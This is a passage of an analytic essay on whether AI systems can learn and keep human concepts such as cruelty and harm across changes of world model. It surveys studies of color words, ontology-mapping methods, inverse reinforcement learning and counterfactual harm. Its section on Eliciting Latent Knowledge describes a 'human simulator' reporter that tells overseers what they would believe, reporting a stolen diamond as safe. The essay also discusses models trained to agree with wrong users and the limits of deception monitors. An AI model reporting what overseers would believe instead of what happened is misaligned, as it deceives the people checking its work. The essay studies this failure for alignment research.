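If this is right, Jackson, Pettit and Smith were wrong to assume that the pattern must lie in the acts alone. But an outsider might still learn the pattern from a model of people, as an AI could learn what counts as harm on the dispositionalist view. A foreigner who lived in China for years could learn to predict what people there would call filial piety. McDowell could answer that someone who only predicts our judgments doesn't see the point of them. Even if that is true, an outsider could still learn where the word applies. How good a model of people this would take, and whether any existing AI has one, are empirical questions.

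### People who have never seen a color

People blind from birth hear color words all their lives but lack the experience that sighted people rely on to apply them. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) reviews what they learn. Many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that the colors form a circle, and they can reason about causes and effects involving color. In a small study, 12 people blind from birth judged colors much as sighted people did on many emotional scales, although individuals varied a lot.

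*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results. Blind and sighted adults gave almost the same judgments about which visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", are close in meaning. Both groups associate blue with cold and red with heat, and researchers could predict these associations from the contexts in which color words occur. When people matched animals to colors, both groups' answers were related to word meanings derived from text, more strongly for blind people. This suggests that blind people learn much of what they know about color from patterns in language, as a language model does.

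Sight still makes a difference. Campbell and colleagues used parents' reports to compare the vocabularies of 36 blind children and 72 sighted ones. Most blind children build a vocabulary more slowly, so the researchers matched each with two sighted children who said the same number of words. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see". According to Banks and colleagues, blind and sighted adults store general knowledge about color in the same part of the temporal lobe, but sighted adults also use the visual cortex to represent what colors look like.

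A person can also know a great deal about a concept and still be unable to apply it in practice. Banks and colleagues give the example of a blind person trying to match a shirt to trousers. This person may know exactly how navy is related to black, and which of them people wear to funerals, but can't tell whether the shirt is navy or black without asking somebody or using a device.

An AI that reads about an act of cruelty has the evidence that people respond to, even if it doesn't respond as they do. When people read about the guard and the prisoner, they judge the guard cruel from the same sentences that the AI receives. By contrast, if a written description of a shirt leaves out the color, a reader can't work it out by thinking. The AI would be more like the person with the shirt if it had to judge events from camera footage that didn't show the look on the prisoner's face.

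An AI may also be more of an outsider than blind people are. Blind people lack one sense, but they share nearly all the interests and feelings McDowell had in mind, and they can ask a sighted friend what "garish" means and understand why it matters. So their success with color words is good evidence that a mind can learn where a concept applies without having the experience, but weaker evidence that it can do so without sharing the concerns.

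### What language models learn about words

Many language models have learned from text alone, without the other senses that blind people rely on. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, using instructions like those given to human raters. Seven of the scales covered things like emotion and how easy a word is to picture, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of body parts.

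For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of scales, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. All six such results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Models also trained on images agreed better with people on scales related to vision.

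This is mildly encouraging about harm, which has more to do with emotion than with smells or leg movements. But the instructions for at least one scale were to rate how arousing "human beings think each word is", so a model could answer by predicting people's reactions without having any of its own. That would be enough to learn where a concept applies, if the predictions stayed accurate for new cases.

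Open-ended questions produce a much larger difference. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, by repeating an experiment in which psychologists asked people what abstract words such as "justice" brought to mind. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 words. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and mere word associations. They then checked whether the words that drew many emotional answers from people also drew many from models, and did the same for the other categories.

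The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would have reached about 0.97. The 293 words were English translations from a German study, which could explain some of the difference. But a second experiment with another set of 236 abstract words gave a similar result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 between people. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. They were also more like one another than like people, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

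The models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the dimensions for them. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers also found features inside one family of models that tracked some of these dimensions. When they strengthened such a feature, the model produced more answers of the matching kind. They conclude that the models have the information but don't use it as people do unless someone asks.

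An AI like this could fail to apply a concept unless someone asks about it. For example, it might correctly answer that a new staffing plan would humiliate the residents of a nursing home if a manager asked about that, but never mention humiliation if the manager only asked for the plan's drawbacks.

Chlapanis and colleagues measured what a word brings to mind, not which cases it applies to, so the low correlations don't show that the models misapply the words. Two people can agree about which verdicts are just even if one thinks first of courtrooms and the other of a quarrel over a toy.

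### Color inside neural networks

Researchers can compare a network's internal arrangement of colors with a measured human one. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, did this for six fairly small models, five of which had learned only from text. They gave the models thousands of color descriptions in up to ten languages, some plain ("dark green") and others fanciful ("garden's darkest night"). They compared the distances between colors inside each model with the distances in CIELAB, a standard map on which colors that look more different to people are further apart.

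The models' agreement with the map was between 0 and 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Their arrangements for different languages agreed better with each other, at 0.15 to 0.7. So the models had learned something about color that is partly shared across languages but doesn't much resemble how colors look. Even so, simple classifiers working from the models' internal states sorted colors into categories with 96.7 percent accuracy, so the categories were recoverable from models that arrange colors quite differently from us. That accuracy is less impressive because a description like "dark green" already contains the name of the category.

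Networks that receive images come closer to human color perception. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven of them with a model of human color naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model has 86 overlapping categories, so a color can be partly red and partly dark red. The researchers showed the networks 330 standard colors and measured how closely each network's arrangement of the colors matched the human one. Networks trained to fill in missing parts of pictures did best, scoring 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the best of the others. When the researchers controlled for how different the colors look on the standard color map, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.28.

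Networks that had learned to match pictures with captions did worse on this measure, even though people wrote the captions. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network must preserve color to rebuild a picture, but can discard some color when it only has to match a caption. The networks also differed in size and data, so Igali and Shamoi don't claim to have shown that the type of training caused the difference.

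Digital pictures record light in red, green and blue channels, which engineers chose to suit human eyes, so the networks began with something close to our receptor weights. These results therefore don't show that a network can acquire human color categories just by looking at the world. An AI with a spectrometer would not start with those weights. For value concepts, nobody has built a comparable device that filters events by their relevance to human concerns.

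*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) tested associations that depend more on culture. The study used a board game in which players link words to 480 colors. Together, 325 people chose colors for 100 words, and the researchers compared their choices with those of 162 models that connect pictures with language. The models chose much as people did for food and plants. They matched people less closely on abstract words and popular culture, and often defaulted to blue.

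The researchers had included the word "tractor" because a song about a yellow tractor is popular among Spanish speakers. Real tractors are often red or green, but the mostly Spanish-speaking participants overwhelmingly chose yellow. Nobody could have predicted this by studying tractors, but a model that had learned enough about Spanish speakers could have done so easily. The same may be true of cruelty, which a model might learn easily by studying people even if it could find no pattern in the cruel acts themselves.

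### How much success with words shows

All of these studies used familiar words and colors, or descriptions that people had already given. Even the morality ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected were for single nouns. A model could do well on such tests by having learned either how people respond to situations or what people usually write about well-known ones. The two would lead to different answers only in new situations.

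A better test would use cases that nobody has written about. For example, in an imaginary town, people always repay debts by leaving the money on the lender's doorstep at night, because being seen repaying a debt is a disgrace. One morning a lender meets a borrower in the market and loudly thanks him for the money. Most readers can see that this might be cruel, although thanking someone is usually kind. It wouldn't be cruel if the borrower had asked to be thanked in public to mock the custom. Researchers could invent several hundred such cases, change one detail in each, and ask people for their judgments before asking the model.

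Suppose that people agree with the majority's judgment 90 percent of the time, for both familiar and invented cases. A model that scored close to 90 percent on both would apply "cruel" about as well as a typical person, but one that scored 90 percent on the familiar cases and 60 percent on the invented ones would have learned little more than a list of familiar cases. The results would also be evidence about shapelessness. For example, if many models failed on the invented cases, no matter how many examples they had seen, McDowell's suspicion that outsiders can't learn such concepts would look much stronger.

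Even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the model grasps the concept, because on McDowell's view a mind might get every case right and still not see why the cases belong together. A poor score doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept either. Väyrynen quotes Blackburn's remark that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". Someone who sees nothing cruel in bear-baiting may understand the word and still have terrible judgment. To call them mistaken, we have to assume that they mean the same thing by "cruel" as we do.

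For someone deciding whether to trust an AI, whether it applies a concept to the right cases matters more than whether it grasps the concept in McDowell's sense. If an AI reliably identified cruelty in new situations, and had reason to avoid it, we could accept that it didn't see the point of the concept. Grasp is worth having because someone who sees the point of a concept can apply it to cases far from any example. A capable AI is likely to create such cases, since it may devise technologies and institutions that no one has judged. The learning guarantee of 312 examples wouldn't cover them. An AI that lacked the human response would then have to recognize that it had gone beyond its examples and ask people, as a blind person asks about the shirt.

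### Distinctions with no human counterpart

An AI might also get the tested cases right by using a concept that isn't ours. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that no human concept captures. They say only experiments can test the hypothesis that language models rely on such distinctions.

One argument for the hypothesis is mathematical. An idealized network has infinitely many possible internal states, and those states have more properties than there are finite descriptions, so some of the properties can't be described in any human language. This doesn't show that any network uses such a property. The argument also depends on the idealization. A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, *N*. There are 2^*N* ways to divide those states into two groups, and in principle we could describe each by listing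 the states in one group. But the lists would be far too long for anyone to read, so in practice we might still be unable to understand some of a network's distinctions.

Human languages differ in the distinctions they draw. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. English speakers can learn this easily because they see the difference. When we try to learn a distinction that a network draws, we might have only a record of when some internal pattern was active.

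Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can study such a pattern before they know what it represents. They can find where it occurs, strengthen or suppress it, and measure how the model's behavior changes. But most methods for examining networks start from a human category and look for something that matches it, so they are better at finding our concepts than others. Monitoring systems that look for deception or harmful intent have the same limitation.

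If a model did use such a distinction, people would be the outsiders, like the foreigner watching the dance. They would have a finite list of cases in which the pattern was active and would have to work out how to apply the distinction to new ones. Since the network is finite, there would be some rule to find, but it might be too complicated for a person to learn.

Suppose the pattern behind a model's use of "cruel" has matched human judgments in every case anyone has tried. Researchers who labeled the pattern "cruelty" could still be wrong. To check, they could search for situations that activate it strongly, including strange ones no person would think of, and ask people whether those situations are cruel. Wherever people said no, either the model would have made a mistake about cruelty or it would have a different concept that happened to fit all the earlier cases.

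## Can a procedure carry a concept from one world model to another?

Asking people about one strange case after another is slow, and we would have to start again whenever the AI changed its world model. The diamond maximizer's programmers needed a more general procedure that takes a goal written for one model and rewrites it for another. De Blanc's 2011 method does this for small models, and working through it shows which parts of the rewriting are mechanical.

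### Matching two models by what they predict

Each of de Blanc's models has a finite number of hidden states. At every step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has tables T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. The models may have different numbers of states, but they share the agent's actions and sensor readings.

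The procedure looks for a mapping φ that translates each new state into probabilities over the old states. The old utilities then carry over, because a new state *s* is worth the average utility of the old states *t* it translates into:

U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) · U₀(*t*)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a mapping ψ in the other direction and requires that each model be able to reproduce the other's predictions. For example, we can predict what an action will do in the new model by using T₁ directly, or by translating the starting state into the old model with φ, applying T₀, and translating the result back with ψ. The two predictions should agree, and so should the sensor readings that the models predict for matching states.

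De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). It is zero when the probabilities P and Q agree, and large when Q makes something unlikely that P makes likely. The procedure picks φ and ψ to minimize

Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sum runs over actions and each D adds up the divergences for every starting state.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A computer search started from random mappings between the two models and improved them in small steps. Different runs got stuck at different answers, but the best of ten matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new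 one and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old interior ones. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other location got 0, as we would hope. If the goal had been to stand second from the left, the new second location would have been worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

### When two mappings fit equally well

Suppose a robot looks after a patient behind a closed door. Its old model has two states, "comfortable", worth 1, and "in pain", worth 0. If the robot waits, the patient has a 0.9 probability of staying in the same state for the next minute. If it changes the dose of a drug, the patient is equally likely to end up in either state. A call light is on in 10 percent of minutes when the patient is comfortable and 60 percent of minutes when the patient is in pain.

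The robot then adopts a new model based on nerve signals. This model also has two states, *p* and *q*, which nobody has named. Waiting and changing the dose work as before. The light is on 10 percent of the time in *p* and 60 percent of the time in *q*.

If φ translates *p* as "comfortable" and *q* as "in pain", every prediction agrees and the total is 0. If φ swaps them, the predictions about waiting and dosing still agree, because the two states behave alike in those respects, but the predictions about the light differ. The divergence for *p* is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.55, and for *q* it is 0.75. The other direction adds the same amounts, so the total is 2.60 and the procedure rejects the swap.

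Now suppose someone disconnects the light. Both mappings score 0, and they give opposite values.

| | *p* is "comfortable" | *p* is "in pain" |
|---|---|---|
| Total, light on 10% and 60% of the time | 0 | 2.60 |
| Total, light on 10% and 11% of the time | 0 | 0.002 |
| Total, light disconnected | 0 | 0 |
| Value of *p* | 1 | 0 |

If a scan shows that the patient is in *p*, the robot should wait under one mapping and change the dose under the other. The procedure can't choose between them, because de Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. This is reasonable, since new states have no labels. But "in pain" is also a label, so the procedure can't use anything we know about pain beyond what the old model predicts.

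Exact ties should be rare, because real pain has many effects, but near ties are more worrying. If the light were on 10 percent of the time in one state and 11 percent in the other, the wrong mapping would score only 0.002 worse than the right one, and a small error elsewhere in either model could outweigh that difference.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs a starting model that people understand well enough to assign utilities by hand. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents don't have that limitation, but their theorem guarantees a translation only for concepts that meet its conditions, and the concept of harm may not meet them.

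### When the thing we value is only in our model

Nobody has written down a utility function for human values, so an AI would have to learn one. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth explains why it is hard to say even what the AI should learn. People want strangers they will never meet to be happy, not merely to look happy. Their values are therefore about variables they infer using their world model, such as whether a smiling person is happy, rather than about anything they observe. To serve those values, an AI has to work out what such variables correspond to in its own model, and some may correspond to nothing.

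Wentworth imagines an AI that shows us pictures of possible worlds and asks us to rank them. In some, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. We would rank such a world low if the pictures included news footage of mass graves, but otherwise we probably wouldn't notice the genocide. The AI might conclude that we mind genocide only when it makes the news. It could ask us to rank its possible actions instead, but we can't foresee all their effects, and some might not fit our world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern one.

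Wentworth also asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI will predict badly if it adopts that person's world model, but if it keeps its own, what the person values is undefined.

People who only want ghosts not to be unhappy might be satisfied to learn that there are none. Abram Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* (2021) describes a harder case, in which people explain nearly all their values, including honesty and not killing relatives, by what would please the ghosts of their ancestors. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop every value they had explained that way, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold without believing in ghosts. They may not trust their own first reaction, so an AI that predicted it perfectly still wouldn't know what they should do. De Blanc's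 procedure would return the best-fitting mapping even if it fit badly, though a high total mismatch would be a warning.

Harm is probably more like Demski's other example, depression, than like ghosts. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. Suppose an AI understood depression as such a set, with no separate variable for depression, and people couldn't understand it that way. The AI should not settle for convincing people that depression has been cured, and it would do a poor job of helping them if it adopted their cruder model.

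Wentworth proposes finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that this is quite the right target, because there may be no good translation, and then the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. Demski would rather have the AI use models that, by our own standards, track what we care about. For example, we can judge that an eminent psychiatrist tracks depression better than we do. This makes people the judges of what counts as a better model, which seems right for a concept that is partly ours to revise. But the standard is only as reliable as our judgment of experts, and an AI could seem as qualified as the psychiatrist without being so.

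### Inferring concepts and values together

An AI can also learn values by watching what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers the rewards someone is pursuing from their behavior, usually by assuming that they act more or less optimally in the world as it really is. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that this inference can go wrong when the person doesn't see the world that way. Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross the street. An observer who assumes that this person understands bike lanes might infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

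Let R be the person's rewards, T how the world really works, and T′ the simplified version of it that the person plans with. The usual method computes

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) · P(R)

while Rane and colleagues infer both unknowns at once:

P(R, T′ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T′) · P(R, T′)

They give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

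Suppose we watch Alice in three neighborhoods. In two of them, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she gets fast food. In the third, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. Assume, for illustration, that people who think they can reach both places choose their favorite 90 percent of the time. The table shows how probable her three choices are under each hypothesis.

| | Knows about unlocked buildings | Doesn't know |
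|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Prefers fast food | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings uses only the middle column and is 90 percent sure that she prefers fast food. If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, an observer who considers both columns is 83 percent sure that she prefers the bakery.

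Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the mistake can cost. The difference in performance between an AI that models the person's simplified world and one that doesn't is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T′‖₁

Here γ is how much the next step's reward counts relative to the current step's, |R|max is the largest possible reward, and the last factor measures how far the person's version of the world departs from the real one. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore matter much more when an AI plans far ahead, though the formula doesn't show that it will.

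To test whether the problem arises in practice, they simulated walkers in three mazes whose walls had gaps that some walkers didn't notice. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred a pink goal but didn't notice the gaps, so it reached that goal in only one of the three mazes. The usual method inferred the wrong preferred goal with high confidence. Joint inference identified the right one, and it did about as well as the usual method in the three easier scenarios.

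They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the gaps. In the easier scenarios, 98 or 99 percent of participants identified the preferred goal. In the hardest one, 70 percent did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of joint inference and at 0.76 with those of the usual method. These correlations are weak evidence because there were only four scenarios, but the 70 percent result suggests that most people take into account what someone doesn't know when judging what that person wants.

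Rane and colleagues simplified the task by telling the program exactly what a walker might fail to notice, and they acknowledge that the real world has countless such features. The program also already had the concept of a gap, so it only had to infer whether the walker had it. An AI that lacks one of our concepts has the opposite problem, because it can't include that concept among its hypotheses about how we see the world.

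Demski cites a more general obstacle, Stuart Armstrong's result that behavior alone doesn't determine values, even if we favor simple explanations. Someone who always picks what they like best behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what they like least. Joint inference rules out the second description only if we build in assumptions about how people make mistakes.

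*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to ratings. It assumes that a person rates an AI's work by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they like it. If we know what the person believed, we can attribute the rating to those believed features instead of the real ones. For example, suppose a reviewer gives 2 points to a piece of code that seems valid and −3 to another that is also valid but has a security flaw the reviewer notices. Validity is then worth 2 and a flaw −5. If the first piece has a flaw that the reviewer missed, its real value to them is −3. But if the reviewer had never noticed a flaw, the ratings would fit any weight for flaws, and an AI could conclude that the reviewer liked flaws.

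This is one of the more hopeful results, because it implies that people don't have to judge every case correctly. They only need to recognize harm in enough cases to show how much it matters to them. But the result requires knowing what they believed, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify that exactly. They prove that a substitute is enough if fixed weighted sums of its features reproduce the person's own features, both as they are and as the person believes them to be, and if the ratings then leave no ambiguity. They suggest building the substitute from a large general-purpose AI model. Researchers already use tools called sparse autoencoders to turn such a model's internal states into features that people can interpret, by much the same kind of weighted sum. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical.

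### Translating the model or predicting the human

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why training an AI to tell us what happened may not work, even if it already has an accurate model of what happened. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Its designers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

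The designers hope for what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. If the AI's model records what is at every point in space, a direct translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

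Training may not separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because they give the same answers wherever people are right. If people answer all 10,000 training questions correctly, both reporters score 100 percent. If people get 100 of them wrong, the human simulator still scores 100 percent because it reproduces the mistakes, while the direct translator scores 99, so careless labeling favors the wrong reporter. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a real case with the same structure, in which an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its pictures.

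The goals of telling the truth and saying what people would believe can agree throughout training, so the theorem by Friedl and colleagues applies. Even a perfect match between ontologies wouldn't remove the problem.

Penalizing complicated reporters might favor the direct translator, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but this is less likely to work when the AI's ontology is far from ours. The direct translator has to do more work as that ontology moves from solid objects to molecules to fields, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The translator may eventually become the more complicated of the two, and the penalty would then favor the human simulator in the cases where we most need a translator. Christiano and colleagues worry less about these neat layers of physics than about messy internal concepts that people wouldn't recognize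 as concepts.

Other penalties also have counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then ran a contest for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but for each main family of proposals it could still describe a situation in which they would fail. One idea was to require that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. If a series of thieves each raise a fake screen in front of the camera faster than the last, a human simulator reports the thefts until the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch, and then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. A direct translator reports every theft. But if the AI stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" makes a small change to its internal state and a large change in what that state represents, so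 the direct translator may be the one whose answers change abruptly.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method with no conceivable failure, but one with a few strange failures might still work well in practice. In 2021 they hoped to see within a year either major progress on the problem or a clear sense of why it is hard. Five years later, the result by Friedl and colleagues makes it clearer why it is hard.

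In early experiments, Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) trained language models with imperfect feedback and described in each prompt how reliable the evaluator was. After training, they described an evaluator better than any in the training data. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and training rewarded it for agreeing with users even when they were wrong. A model trained without the descriptions accepted 47.9 percent of wrong answers, while one trained with them accepted 21.6 percent when the evaluator was described as impossible to sway. The method worked in six of nine runs.

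In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles. The descriptions limited the damage from bad feedback, raising the model's score for even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 percent, but the same model had scored 82.0 percent before any of this training.

A model trained this way might still be a human simulator, but one that simulates a better human. This hardly matters for addition, because an evaluator whom nobody can sway gives the right answer, and the model can do the arithmetic to find it. To answer questions about harm, however, the model would have to predict what an ideal evaluator would say about cases that no real evaluator has judged, and its prediction would depend on the concept we were trying to check.

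### Could a translator work without knowing our values?

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain factual questions, such as whether the camera shows what is really in the room. They think answers to even a narrow range of such questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. If so, we could build the translator first and work on values later.

But as with carbon-14, how we extend even a factual concept to new cases can depend on what we want it for. Suppose a plan grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault. A jeweler would say the diamond is gone, but a manufacturer who was going to grind it up for polishing might say it is still there. Similarly, replacing every molecule in an object with its mirror image would make no difference to a glass of water but could make a medicine useless. A translator given only the physics would have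 no basis for treating the medicine differently from the water.

The translator could output "unclear" in such cases, and the AI could avoid plans that lead to them. That would often be enough, because we don't need to settle what to say about diamond dust if the AI can choose a plan that leaves the diamond whole. But the translator would still have to detect which changes make the answer unclear, and sometimes, as in the medicine example, this depends on what matters to us.

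How much a translator has to know about our values probably depends on the concept. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification is a range of problems that need different methods. Some changes of model are simple reductions. In others, many arrangements can realize the old concept, or the old and new concepts are incommensurable. Temperature is close to a simple reduction, so a translator could carry it over without knowing why anyone cares about it. Pain is harder because many physical states might realize it. To carry over harm, the translator would also have to know which pains and losses we count as harm, and that is already knowledge of our values.

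### Three targets for the translator

Suppose an AI's new model shows that some patients feel pain while sedated for surgery but never remember it or complain. People who talked about harm before this discovery hadn't considered this case. What should the translator report?

A realist wants the translator to find the variable in the AI's model that matches harm itself. Human answers are evidence about which variable that is, but once it is found, the translator's reports should override mistaken human answers. If forgotten pain has the same nature as other harms, the translator should report it as harm even if every surgeon disagrees. A realist considers a human simulator a failure. The patient behind the closed door is either in pain or not, and when two mappings tie, one of them is wrong even if nobody can tell which.

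A dispositionalist needs a direct translator for the event and a human simulator for the response. The AI should work out from its own model what the patient went through, then predict how people would respond if they fully imagined it. The simulator that Christiano and colleagues warn about goes wrong because it predicts how people would respond to the video rather than to the event itself. The designers also have to specify which people and conditions count.

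A projectivist wants the translator to carry over our opposition, so that the AI opposes under its new description whatever we opposed under the old one. The projectivist doesn't think there is a property for the translator to match. Where our old attitude doesn't settle a case, as with forgotten pain, the AI should give us the facts and let us decide, or predict what we would decide after careful thought. Demski's suggestion that people set the standard for a better model fits this view well. But a projectivist would also want to know whether the AI minded the pain, and no test of its translations could show that.

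All three targets require an accurate report of what happened in the operating room, so a reliable direct translator for ordinary facts would be useful whichever view of harm is correct.

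## Do harm, person and consent stand or fall together?

A surgeon who knowingly removes a kidney that the patient wanted to keep harms a person without consent. Although harm, person and consent often apply together, an AI that keeps one of these concepts through an ontology shift may not keep the others, because each requires different information. Johnston's test, which measures how many of our core beliefs about a thing survive a discovery, also gives a different result for each concept.

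### Harm needs a comparison

Most people believe that harm has a cause and leaves its victim worse off, that withholding a gift is not harm, and that "Did that harm her?" has one right answer. The last belief is the most likely to prove false, because whether she is worse off depends on what we compare her condition with.

On the standard view, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off on balance without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. When utility depends only on the outcome, the harm done by an action *a* that led to outcome *y* is

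*h* = Σ P(*y*\* | *a*, *y*) · max(0, U(*y*\*) − U(*y*))

where *y*\* ranges over the outcomes that a default action, such as doing nothing, might have had for the same person, and U is how good an outcome is for that person. The maximum leaves out cases in which the default would have been no better.

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent, who are allergic to it. Under either treatment 80 percent survive, but treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its expected harm is zero. Half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 2 offsets this harm by saving more of the patients who would otherwise have died. Its expected benefit is 0.4,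 compared with 0.3 for treatment 1.

A hospital AI that kept only survival rates would have the same record for both treatments, so it would have lost the category of harm. To recover it, the AI needs to model what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, which nobody can observe directly. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, if an AI's objective depends only on what happens and not on what would have happened otherwise, some change in its environment will lead it to cause needless harm, even after retraining. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

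We can't tell whether an AI has kept this information just by watching what it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe two world models that a medical AI might have. Both give the same predictions for how patients respond to each of two treatments, but their predictions differ for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. In one model, the first treatment works for 20 percent of these patients and the second for 80 percent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The AI's past behavior fits both models, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose for these patients. Bellot and colleagues state that the same limit applies to an AI's view of how harmful its decisions are.

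### One crash, three verdicts

The comparative account has trouble with events that come just before something equally bad. In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off without it, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from problems like this that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved concepts.

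Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to save the concept with a better account of causation. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than a default level of well-being, *d*.
2. A different action would have caused a better outcome, if we may hold some other facts as they actually were.

The harm is strict if the alternative action would also have turned out no worse when we hold nothing fixed. Batman's heart attack harms him because the cannonball did not in fact kill him, and if we hold that fixed and take away the heart attack, he lives.

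The second condition makes the verdict depend on which facts the model has variables for. Beckers and colleagues describe a case in which Bob's self-driving car comes upon a stationary car in its lane. Bob would need up to 10 seconds to take over, but the cars will collide in 8. His car steers into the safety fence, and he is mildly injured. Let his outcome be worth 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and let *d* be 1.

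We can start with a model whose only variables are the obstacle, the car's action and Bob's outcome, and whose only actions are steering into the fence and doing nothing. Doing nothing would have given Bob 0, which is worse than the 0.5 he got when the car steered into the fence, so in this model the car didn't harm him.

We can now split the collision into two variables, one for hitting the fence and one for hitting the other car. The car never hit the other car. If we hold that fixed and have the car do nothing, Bob is unhurt and gets 1, so steering into the fence harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because doing nothing gives him 0 if we hold nothing fixed. This is the manufacturer's view, that the car harmed Bob but was justified.

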